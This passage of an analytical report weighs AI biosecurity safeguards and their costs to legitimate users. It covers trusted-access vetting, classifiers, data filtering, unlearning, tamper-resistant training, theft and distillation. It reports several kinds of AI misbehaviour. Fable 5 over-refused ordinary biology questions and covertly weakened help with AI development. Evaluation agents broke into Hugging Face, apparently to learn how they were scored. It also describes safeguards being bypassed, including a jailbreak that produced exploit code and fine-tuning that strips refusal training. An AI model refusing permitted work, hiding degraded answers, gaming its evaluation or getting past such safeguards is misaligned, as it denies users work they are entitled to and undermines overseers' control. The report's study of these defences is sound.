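Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support its premise that classifiers aren't enough by themselves, but it is less clear whether vetting would have done better. A reviewer has more time than a classifier and can check the institution, so a reviewer would probably have stopped the chikungunya project. With the venom project, the reviewer would have seen a state-supported search for new painkillers and faced much the same uncertainty as the classifier did.

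### False, shared and stolen credentials

A vetting decision applies to whoever uses the account, who may not be the person who applied. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case had created its account from a random email address shortly before use. Its customers then exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, all under one identity. Anyone judging the user's purpose from the account's history would have been reading messages from more than a dozen unrelated people.

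Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. Anthropic describes hackers who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that customer had belonged to a trusted access programme, the thieves might have gained its permissions. OpenAI's requirement to report unauthorised access within 24 hours is meant for this situation, but it helps only once the customer has noticed the theft.

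People with fraudulent accounts can also use a model's answers to copy its abilities into a new model that lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories trained their own models on its models' answers, a form of the distillation that Lee and colleagues used to make unlearning last. In the company's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. A classifier that screens for virology would not flag those answers.

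Nearly all of these incidents involved ordinary accounts and models below the Mythos class. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which involved distillation. This is encouraging, but the models were new, and the company can count only the misuse it detects. There is still no public record of how a vetted programme handles an applicant with genuine credentials and a hidden purpose.

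The case of one of the hackers suggests that such an applicant would be hard to spot. According to the threat report, the hacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. On an application form, those payments would have looked like proof of honest security work.

OpenAI's rules on insider threats could help a university notice a researcher like this, since a colleague may see things that an outside reviewer can't. The rules would do little if the institution itself had ordered the work.

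## Open release, stolen weights and misuse by the model itself

Classifiers and identity checks run on computers the developer controls. Someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without either, and the developer can't see their requests, cut off their access or correct a mistake with an update.

Gates inside the model are only slightly more robust. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training at negligible cost. A hidden token gives no protection. After an open release or a theft, the main protection left is that the weights lack some of the dangerous knowledge.

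### What each method still protects

These ratings are rough, because most of the tests behind them used small models.

| Method | User who can only send requests | Customer who can fine-tune | Someone who holds the weights | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Strong, unless the user or a search supplies the missing text | Moderate: the customer has to teach the knowledge again | Moderate, but cheap to overcome with the right data | Useful until the model finds or works out the facts |
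| Unlearning | Fairly strong in small tests | Weak: a little fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge | Weak | Doubtful, because the knowledge is often still there |
| Removable parts | Strong while the part is off | Similar to filtering in small tests | Similar to filtering if the copy lacks the part, none if it includes it | Useful while the part is off |
| Refusal training | Moderate | Weak | Very weak | None, since the model itself does the refusing |
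| Hidden token | Promising but barely tested | Weak | None | Weak |
| Classifiers and user checks | Good against novices, weaker against experts | Partial: the service can still screen answers | None | Partial: classifiers can block some outputs, but user checks do nothing |

The rating for removable parts depends on which copy is released or stolen. A company that serves approved virologists has to store GRAM's virology module, and a thief who took both the module and the core would have the whole model. Any company that keeps an unfiltered model for trusted users runs the same risk.

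### What developers removed from gpt-oss and Evo 2

*TamperBench* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, so an ability that a company keeps behind access controls today may soon be available without them.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after filtering hazardous biology out of its training data. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk threshold. This was a reasonable basis for the release, but it is little evidence of the filter's effect, since the model may have stayed below the threshold because it was less capable in general.

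Researchers outside the company have tested the data filter of another open model, Evo 2, much more directly. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built Evo 2 to read DNA much as a language model reads text. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the model learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of genetic sequence. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The institute says in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that it also made sure the model wouldn't give productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

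The exclusion did make Evo 2 worse at human viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could reverse this. They trained the version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, then measured its perplexity on 12 others:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

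Here $N$ is the number of letters in the sequence, and $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct letter $x_t$ after reading the letters before it. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed evenly would score 4 and a perfect one would score 1. The median for the 12 new viruses fell from 3.83, which is close to guessing, to 3.55, a small improvement. Fine-tuning on viruses of bacteria lowered it to 3.73, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.55. On the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning, the median fell to 2.16, but much of that drop was probably due to memorisation.

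Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. The score was how often the model ranked a mutation that helps above one that doesn't, so chance would give 0.5. The original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, so a better-equipped team might get better results.

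Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how much computing such a recovery takes. The hours in this table are for a single high-end processor:

| Ability tested in Evo 2 | Computing used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new species from a familiar genus | 0.72 hours | As good as on harmless DNA from the original training |
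| Predicting a new genus from a familiar family | Up to about 29 hours | Perplexity about 20% lower in one family, no significant change in the other |
| Ranking the effects of mutations in human viruses | 28.9 hours | Correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |
| The same, read from the model's activations | No fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.159 |

The last row is the most awkward for the developers. Evo 2 had never trained on these viruses, but even before fine-tuning, its activations held about as much information about their mutations as fine-tuning brought out. It had presumably learned general rules about genes from other organisms. ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses, did about as well as Evo 2.

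A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are too limited to exploit readily. The filter's failure therefore exposed little dangerous capability.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version of the same model. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison with protein models, training them in pairs, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones got better at ranking the effects of mutations. The filtered ones got 99 per cent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones. So the filter mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, although most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

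Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral proteins cost $47 to $79 in computing. Larger models cost more to restore, and these figures exclude the work of collecting the sequences, most of which are public.

This matters for release decisions because developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes the more modest claim that filtering slows or deters misuse, partly because fine-tuning has taken time and skill, but does not block it. That barrier is shrinking, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents have already made computational biology easier.

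### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to make fine-tuning itself fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced an early method, TAR. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve little. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

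where $\theta$ is the set of weights, $a(\theta)$ is what the weights become after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the attacks. $L_{\text{tamper}}$ is low if the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still works normally, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The weakness is in the choice of attacks. The developer can simulate only some of them, and a real attacker can pick another.

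The 2026 results are mostly discouraging. Rosati and colleagues found that every earlier defence they tested, including TAR, failed at some fine-tuning speed. TAR was the strongest defence at the slowest speed, where the model scored only 30.7 per cent on hazardous biology after 510 steps, but it failed at the faster speeds.

They also tried their own defence, SpecDef, on the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss. Without it, fine-tuning reached the target score in 193 to 580 steps. With a strong setting, the model broke down within about 10 steps, which counts as a success for the defender. But with a weaker setting and the slowest fine-tuning speed, the attack reached the target in about 16 steps instead of 580, though it damaged the model in at least one run. A badly chosen setting could therefore make the attack easier.

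The strong setting doesn't stop an informed attacker either. The computing needed to undo the defence grows only with the logarithm of its strength, so each tenfold increase in strength adds the same amount of computing.

Other teams are still working on the problem. *TamperBench* subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies used attacks and measures too different for their defences to be compared. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker keeps training, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes simulating attacks on a larger scale. For now, tamper-resistant training isn't a good reason to publish a model that still contains dangerous knowledge.

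### Restricting dangerous data at source

Fine-tuning can restore missing knowledge only if the attacker has the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the most dangerous biological data before anyone can train on it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
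|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
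| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the known forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would bring their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they couldn't take its weights away. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for all scientists, including those without government funding. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and would have the right to appeal.

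The economic argument for this is good. Computing is cheap and widely available, while measuring how mutations change a virus takes money and expertise. If attackers couldn't get those measurements, developers could publish models with less worry. The proposal is mainly about specialised biology models. Its co-author Jassi Pannu told Axios that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

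The fine-tuning experiments partly support the idea. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a particular virus family to do well on it and didn't readily transfer knowledge from other families. But Wei and colleagues found that models easily transfer what they learn between species of the same genus, so a rule that covered only named species would leave an obvious gap.

The proposal's larger weakness is that it covers only new data. Wei and colleagues collected more than 10 million distinct sequences of human viruses from a public database, and the rules wouldn't apply to any of them. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't gain the dangerous abilities from sequences alone and also needs measurements linking a sequence to its effects. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and that the levels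 would need revision if this approach keeps improving. Other countries with major laboratories would also have to adopt similar rules.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the access levels would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists preparing for the next one would still have to apply for access.

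### Theft, insiders and copied answers

Access controls on a closed model protect the public only while the weights stay with the company. Three incidents in 2026 tested companies' security, but there is no evidence that anyone took model weights in any of them.

- **Claude Mythos Preview:** In April, Anthropic limited this model to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. NTI notes reports of unauthorised access within days. These concerned people using the model, not copying it.
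- **An OpenAI engineer:** In October, police arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights.
- **Anthropic's business systems:** Also in October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered these systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights.

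This is reassuring about the weights but less so about everything around them. An employee with access to the weights can bypass every control outside the model at once, and vetting customers doesn't prevent that.

People can also copy knowledge from a closed model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. If access controls block the restricted answers, the copy can't learn from them. But if the requests come from an approved account, the answers contain the restricted knowledge, and the copy has no access controls. A filtered model is safer here because it contains fewer dangerous facts to copy.

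Neither approach solves the whole problem, because copies in Anthropic's experiments gained dangerous abilities even from answers mostly about other subjects. The copies may already have had the facts from their own training and learned from the answers how to reason with them. If so, developers also have to limit bulk requests and look for accounts that collect answers systematically, even if they have removed dangerous knowledge from the model.

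### A model that might misuse what it knows

Checks on users do little against a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Refusal training is no better, because it relies on the model to withhold what it knows. The case for removing dangerous knowledge is that a model can't act on knowledge it doesn't have, whatever its goals.

Developers can also test for missing knowledge more easily than for bad intentions, for instance with Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The test uses fine-tuning to push the model towards correct answers, so it would be hard for a model to hide knowledge it still has.

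How much removal helps depends on whether the model could recover the knowledge. Some facts came from years of experiments and would be hard to rediscover by reasoning alone. A model could work out others, though perhaps only through long reasoning that a monitor might catch. Skills that the model needs for its ordinary work have to stay. As models improve, they will be able to rediscover more, so removal is most useful for models that are capable enough to be dangerous but not yet capable enough to reconstruct what they lack. A model with open web access may be able to look up the missing knowledge instead.

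An incident in July 2026 shows why user checks are not enough. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no customer to check. Agents that knew nothing about hacking probably couldn't have broken in, but giving them the evaluation would also have been pointless.

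The main argument against removing dangerous knowledge is that defenders need much of it too. Project Glasswing, for example, depends on Mythos models being good at finding software flaws. Black and colleagues acknowledge that making a genome model worse at viruses may also hold back vaccine design. They add that attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders can, because a failed vaccine does more harm than a failed weapon. A filter that only makes a model less reliable could therefore hurt vaccine designers more than attackers.

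The argument is stronger for computer security than for biology. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but biological vulnerabilities are much harder to patch, as NTI points out. Giving everyone knowledge of a virus may therefore help attackers long before it helps defenders.

A developer can also give different copies of a model different knowledge. An agent that manages a company's computers unattended has little use for virology, so removing that knowledge hardly affects its work, and a vaccine team can use a more closely supervised version that keeps it. This division works less well for hacking, because an agent that writes and repairs software has to recognise the flaws that an attacker would exploit. The developer has to limit which systems those agents can reach and watch what they do there.

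## What each approach costs legitimate users

Many modern medicines work by binding tightly to a protein in the body, and designing a molecule that does this has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, did this work almost unaided. They chose which part of each target to aim at, ran existing protein design software, and produced 1,320 small proteins for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins and found that 354 bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

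When the models worked on all the targets at once, 26.7 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6 per cent of Opus 4.8's bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate in the field of 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic later reported nearly 50 per cent for Mythos 5.1 on 12 targets. One of the targets was a surface protein of Nipah virus, a dangerous pathogen. Knowing where to block such a protein is close to knowing the answer to Wybitul's example question about antibodies, so a model without that knowledge would probably also be worse at designing the medicine.

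Small laboratories lack more than access to a model, however. A protein that binds well is only the start of developing a drug, and Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the experiment used more resources than most protein designers have. Anthropic let the models spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target.

Attackers and defenders in computer security both start by finding a flaw. Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person reviews. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its programming tool, Claude Code, about 60 per cent less often per session, partly because the public Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities too.

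### Three kinds of loss

Legitimate users can lose access to knowledge in three ways, each with a different remedy.

| Loss | Usual cause | Who bears it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use the knowledge | Removal | Everyone, including people the developer would have approved | Supply the missing text, or fine-tune an open-weight model |
| The system wrongly withholds harmless knowledge | A gate with a wide safety margin | Ordinary users whose questions resemble restricted ones | Use a weaker model or wait for a better classifier |
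| Only vetted users can have the knowledge | A trusted access programme | Professionals in the restricted field | Apply, if they qualify |

The protein experiment gives a rough idea of how much the first loss can differ from the others. If a gate had moved a protein designer from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8, about four fewer designs in every hundred would have bound. If the developer had removed the ability from both models, the designer's success rate would have fallen to the field's usual 10 to 15 per cent. Because the gap between the two models is small, falling back to the weaker one may not protect much, but honest users also lose fairly little.

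Removal also has advantages for users. They don't have to prove who they are or let anyone store their questions for review, and students aren't wrongly refused as suspected terrorists, because the model has no hazardous virology to withhold. But unlearning can damage the model's knowledge of related subjects without the user realising it.

### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected this to frustrate biologists, but says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would block some benign requests.

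The block covered elementary questions. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that the system passed "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported being blocked in Claude Code on practically the first turn of new sessions.

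A user can trigger the biology safeguards without typing anything about biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer who maintains software for an epidemiology group could therefore trigger the safeguards with a request about a spreadsheet. Once the conversation switches to the Opus model, it stays there until the user changes it back, and the old request can then trigger the classifier again.

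Anthropic's August update to the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and school questions, such as interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms, and said doctors would get more help with clinical work.

The 85 per cent figure compares the new classifier with an extremely broad one, so it doesn't measure how many harmless questions the system still diverts. It also provides little information about professional research, which Anthropic continued to exclude. This restriction remained in Fable 5.1 and, in November, in Fable 5.2, and Anthropic still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

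Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the rules mean to allow the content, which makes the remaining burden on legitimate users look smaller. The rules cover dual-use virology whoever asks, so blocking a vaccine designer's virology question counts as correct, even though it is an over-refusal. Anthropic says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but the rules could still block much of what a virologist needs.

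The designer may also have to pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges for biology requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of new text would cost about $1, plus the cost of the answer from the Opus model.

### A test on 120 harmless questions

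The most detailed outside measurement is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated report with no named author. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each one to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of its answer. A script then counted the questions that produced an error message about Anthropic's usage policy.

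| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 per cent. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up, which is good evidence that the blocks came from Fable's safeguards rather than the wording of the prompts or a software fault.

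The overall block rate depends heavily on the choice of subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry and medicine (72 per cent) and none of the other 60, so a tester who had picked more philosophy and less biology would have reported a much lower rate from the same classifier. Excluding virology and computer security, the two subjects in which the tester expected some blocks, leaves the rate at 36 per cent (32 of 90).

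Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample, and the first 15 in a file aren't a random sample. Even with a random sample, the true block rate for virology could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 92 per cent. Chance could easily explain why school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, a finding the report emphasises. The safeguards let through only four of the 30 questions in these two subjects, and if they had treated both subjects alike, all four would have come from the same subject about one time in ten.

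*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI, which evaluates models on practical tasks, also saw refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The cybersecurity result conflicts with the 0 out of 15 above, perhaps because exam questions about security concepts look less dangerous than practical tasks.

It is safe to conclude that Fable 5 originally blocked most ordinary biology questions, and Anthropic never denied this. The exact percentages are less reliable. They are also out of date, because the pattern of blocks fits the launch settings and Anthropic has since replaced the classifier used then.

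### Why a small average can hide a large loss

Soon after launch, Anthropic said the classifiers caused a fallback in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Tech Jack Solutions points out that this average isn't very informative for people whose questions tend to trigger the classifiers.

Wybitul uses a similar average to argue that access controls would be a small burden. Even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. Wybitul thinks model providers would probably accept this, since one existing set of classifiers already refuses about 0.5 per cent of queries by mistake.

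The 0.85 per cent comes from a public dataset of one million anonymised Claude conversations, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of all topics whose descriptions contained one of 13 word fragments, such as "virus", "microb" and "infect", and excluded a few false matches such as "agric". A wider search for any kind of biology gave 2.98 per cent.

Some of the fragments make the estimate too high, because "neuro" and "protei" match brain science and protein chemistry that have nothing to do with pathogens. Other fragments are missing, so a topic described only as vaccine development wouldn't count. A more serious problem is that the conversations came only from the Free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer app. The data excludes companies and laboratories that use the model through their own software or a business contract, and they may well ask about pathogens more often.

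The worst case in this argument also turned out to be too mild. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so 2.98 per cent would have been the closer estimate. Biologists using Fable also had no verification process through which they could gain access. Wybitul's one-time identity check would burden them much less than a refusal every time.

None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude. The larger difficulty is that an average over all queries doesn't show how the burden falls on different people. The following example is purely illustrative. It divides one million queries among three invented groups so that exactly 0.85 per cent of the total is about pathogens:

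| Group | All queries | Queries about pathogens | Share of the group's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Other biologists, doctors and students | 49,000 | 4,900 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 2,900 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 8,500 | 0.85% |

The rule affects most of what the virologists do, although they send only about one in twelve of the restricted queries. Suppose the company narrows the rule and cuts the number of restricted queries by 85 per cent, from 8,500 to 1,275. If it does this entirely by lifting restrictions on basic and medical questions, all 700 of the virologists' queries can remain restricted. The average would then fall to 0.13 per cent with no improvement for the virologists.

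Real test scores show the same effect. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the stricter scoring lowered the model's overall result only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

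The same problem arose in AI development on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. The company disclosed in the model's safety documentation that Fable would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling users, a restriction it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This affected the main work of researchers who build AI models, and their protests led Anthropic to apologise within about a day and make the restriction visible. Goldman reports that part of the anger was about the secrecy. Users who aren't told that an answer has been deliberately weakened may build on it instead of taking the question elsewhere.

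### Waiting, disclosure and exclusion

Vetting can restore most of what access controls withhold from virologists, but they have to wait until a vetting programme exists. On 18 August, ten weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was still preparing one for life scientists, and it announced the first participants soon afterwards. Meanwhile, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only Opus-class models for their research.

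False positives may still interrupt approved users' work, according to an email from Anthropic (2026) to an applicant for its cybersecurity programme. Users can report these errors through a form for staff to review. A day's delay could matter a great deal to a security team dealing with an attack in progress, though it matters little for a long research project.

Applicants also give up privacy. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect personal data. These risks are greater for scientists than for most users, because their questions can reveal an unpublished idea or a drug target before anyone has filed a patent.

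Storing conversations can create problems for legitimate users even without identity checks. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic kept every user's conversations for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, therefore declined to run its verified evaluation rather than expose its secret questions. The public lost an independent measurement of a leading model as a result. Anthropic has since offered eligible businesses other arrangements, but an individual scientist is unlikely to qualify.

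Access controls are hardest on legitimate users who can't meet the conditions. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes checks modelled on the rules that banks use against money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. This is sensible because a university knows who works in its laboratories and an AI company doesn't. But someone between jobs, a retired virologist or the founder of a two-person company has no institution to ask. OpenAI's special access programme for select institutions has the same gap. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

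Scientists whose governments don't issue the required certificates face an additional obstacle. Wybitul suggests approving them manually, which would help if the companies had enough staff who could read the documents and judge the institutions. Otherwise, reviewers would find it easiest to refuse, and a laboratory studying a local outbreak could have a weaker model than one studying the same virus from thousands of miles away.

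A reviewer can also be wrong about a person. 24matins' *Anthropic a bloqué des chercheurs après des usages sensibles de Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision to block the scientists in its five biology cases as a sign of how hard it is to tell legitimate research from dangerous research. If any of those blocks was a mistake, it harmed the scientist much more than one refused question would have.

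### Losing access by government order

Even users who need no approval can lose access because of decisions they don't control. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, the order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

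Fable 5 was due to return worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government approved access for a group of US organisations on 26 June, while talks about other users continued. Companies that had built their work around either model lost access through no fault of their own. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply the nationality rule at once, the rule would still have shut out foreign scientists working in American university laboratories.

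The reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic said that other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension harmed legitimate users considerably and did little to keep those particular flaws from attackers. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, Turner reports, blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

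Within months, Anthropic was allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still barred the model from writing exploits. Users had briefly lost access to an entire model largely over an ability that its successor offers to the public. Users of a downloaded model don't face this kind of interruption, because nobody can recall their copies.

### What the developer pays

Removal is most expensive for a developer that later changes its decision about what to remove. Filtering training data is cheap, but if the developer widens its definition of dangerous knowledge, it may have to pretrain a new model. A developer that removes knowledge from its public model but wants to serve approved scientists also has to train and store a version that keeps it.

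Access controls need constant work. Anthropic's August revision took several weeks, and the company has to keep testing its classifiers as users find new ways around them. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards alone, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. Staff also have to read applications, investigate suspicious accounts and answer complaints about false positives. Unlike the cost of filtering a training set, the cost of this work grows with the number of users.

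Access controls can also make a model appear less capable. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. To make it harder to copy its models through distillation, Anthropic stopped new customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. It expects the change to disrupt software for a small number of existing customers when it applies to everyone.

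If access controls aren't good enough, the developer may have to withhold a finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until the misuse classifiers around its models improve. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the next model, for work on security and alignment. Anthropic had released Fable 5 behind a very broad classifier, which mostly burdened biologists. A pause affects every customer waiting for a better model, including the great majority who never ask about viruses.
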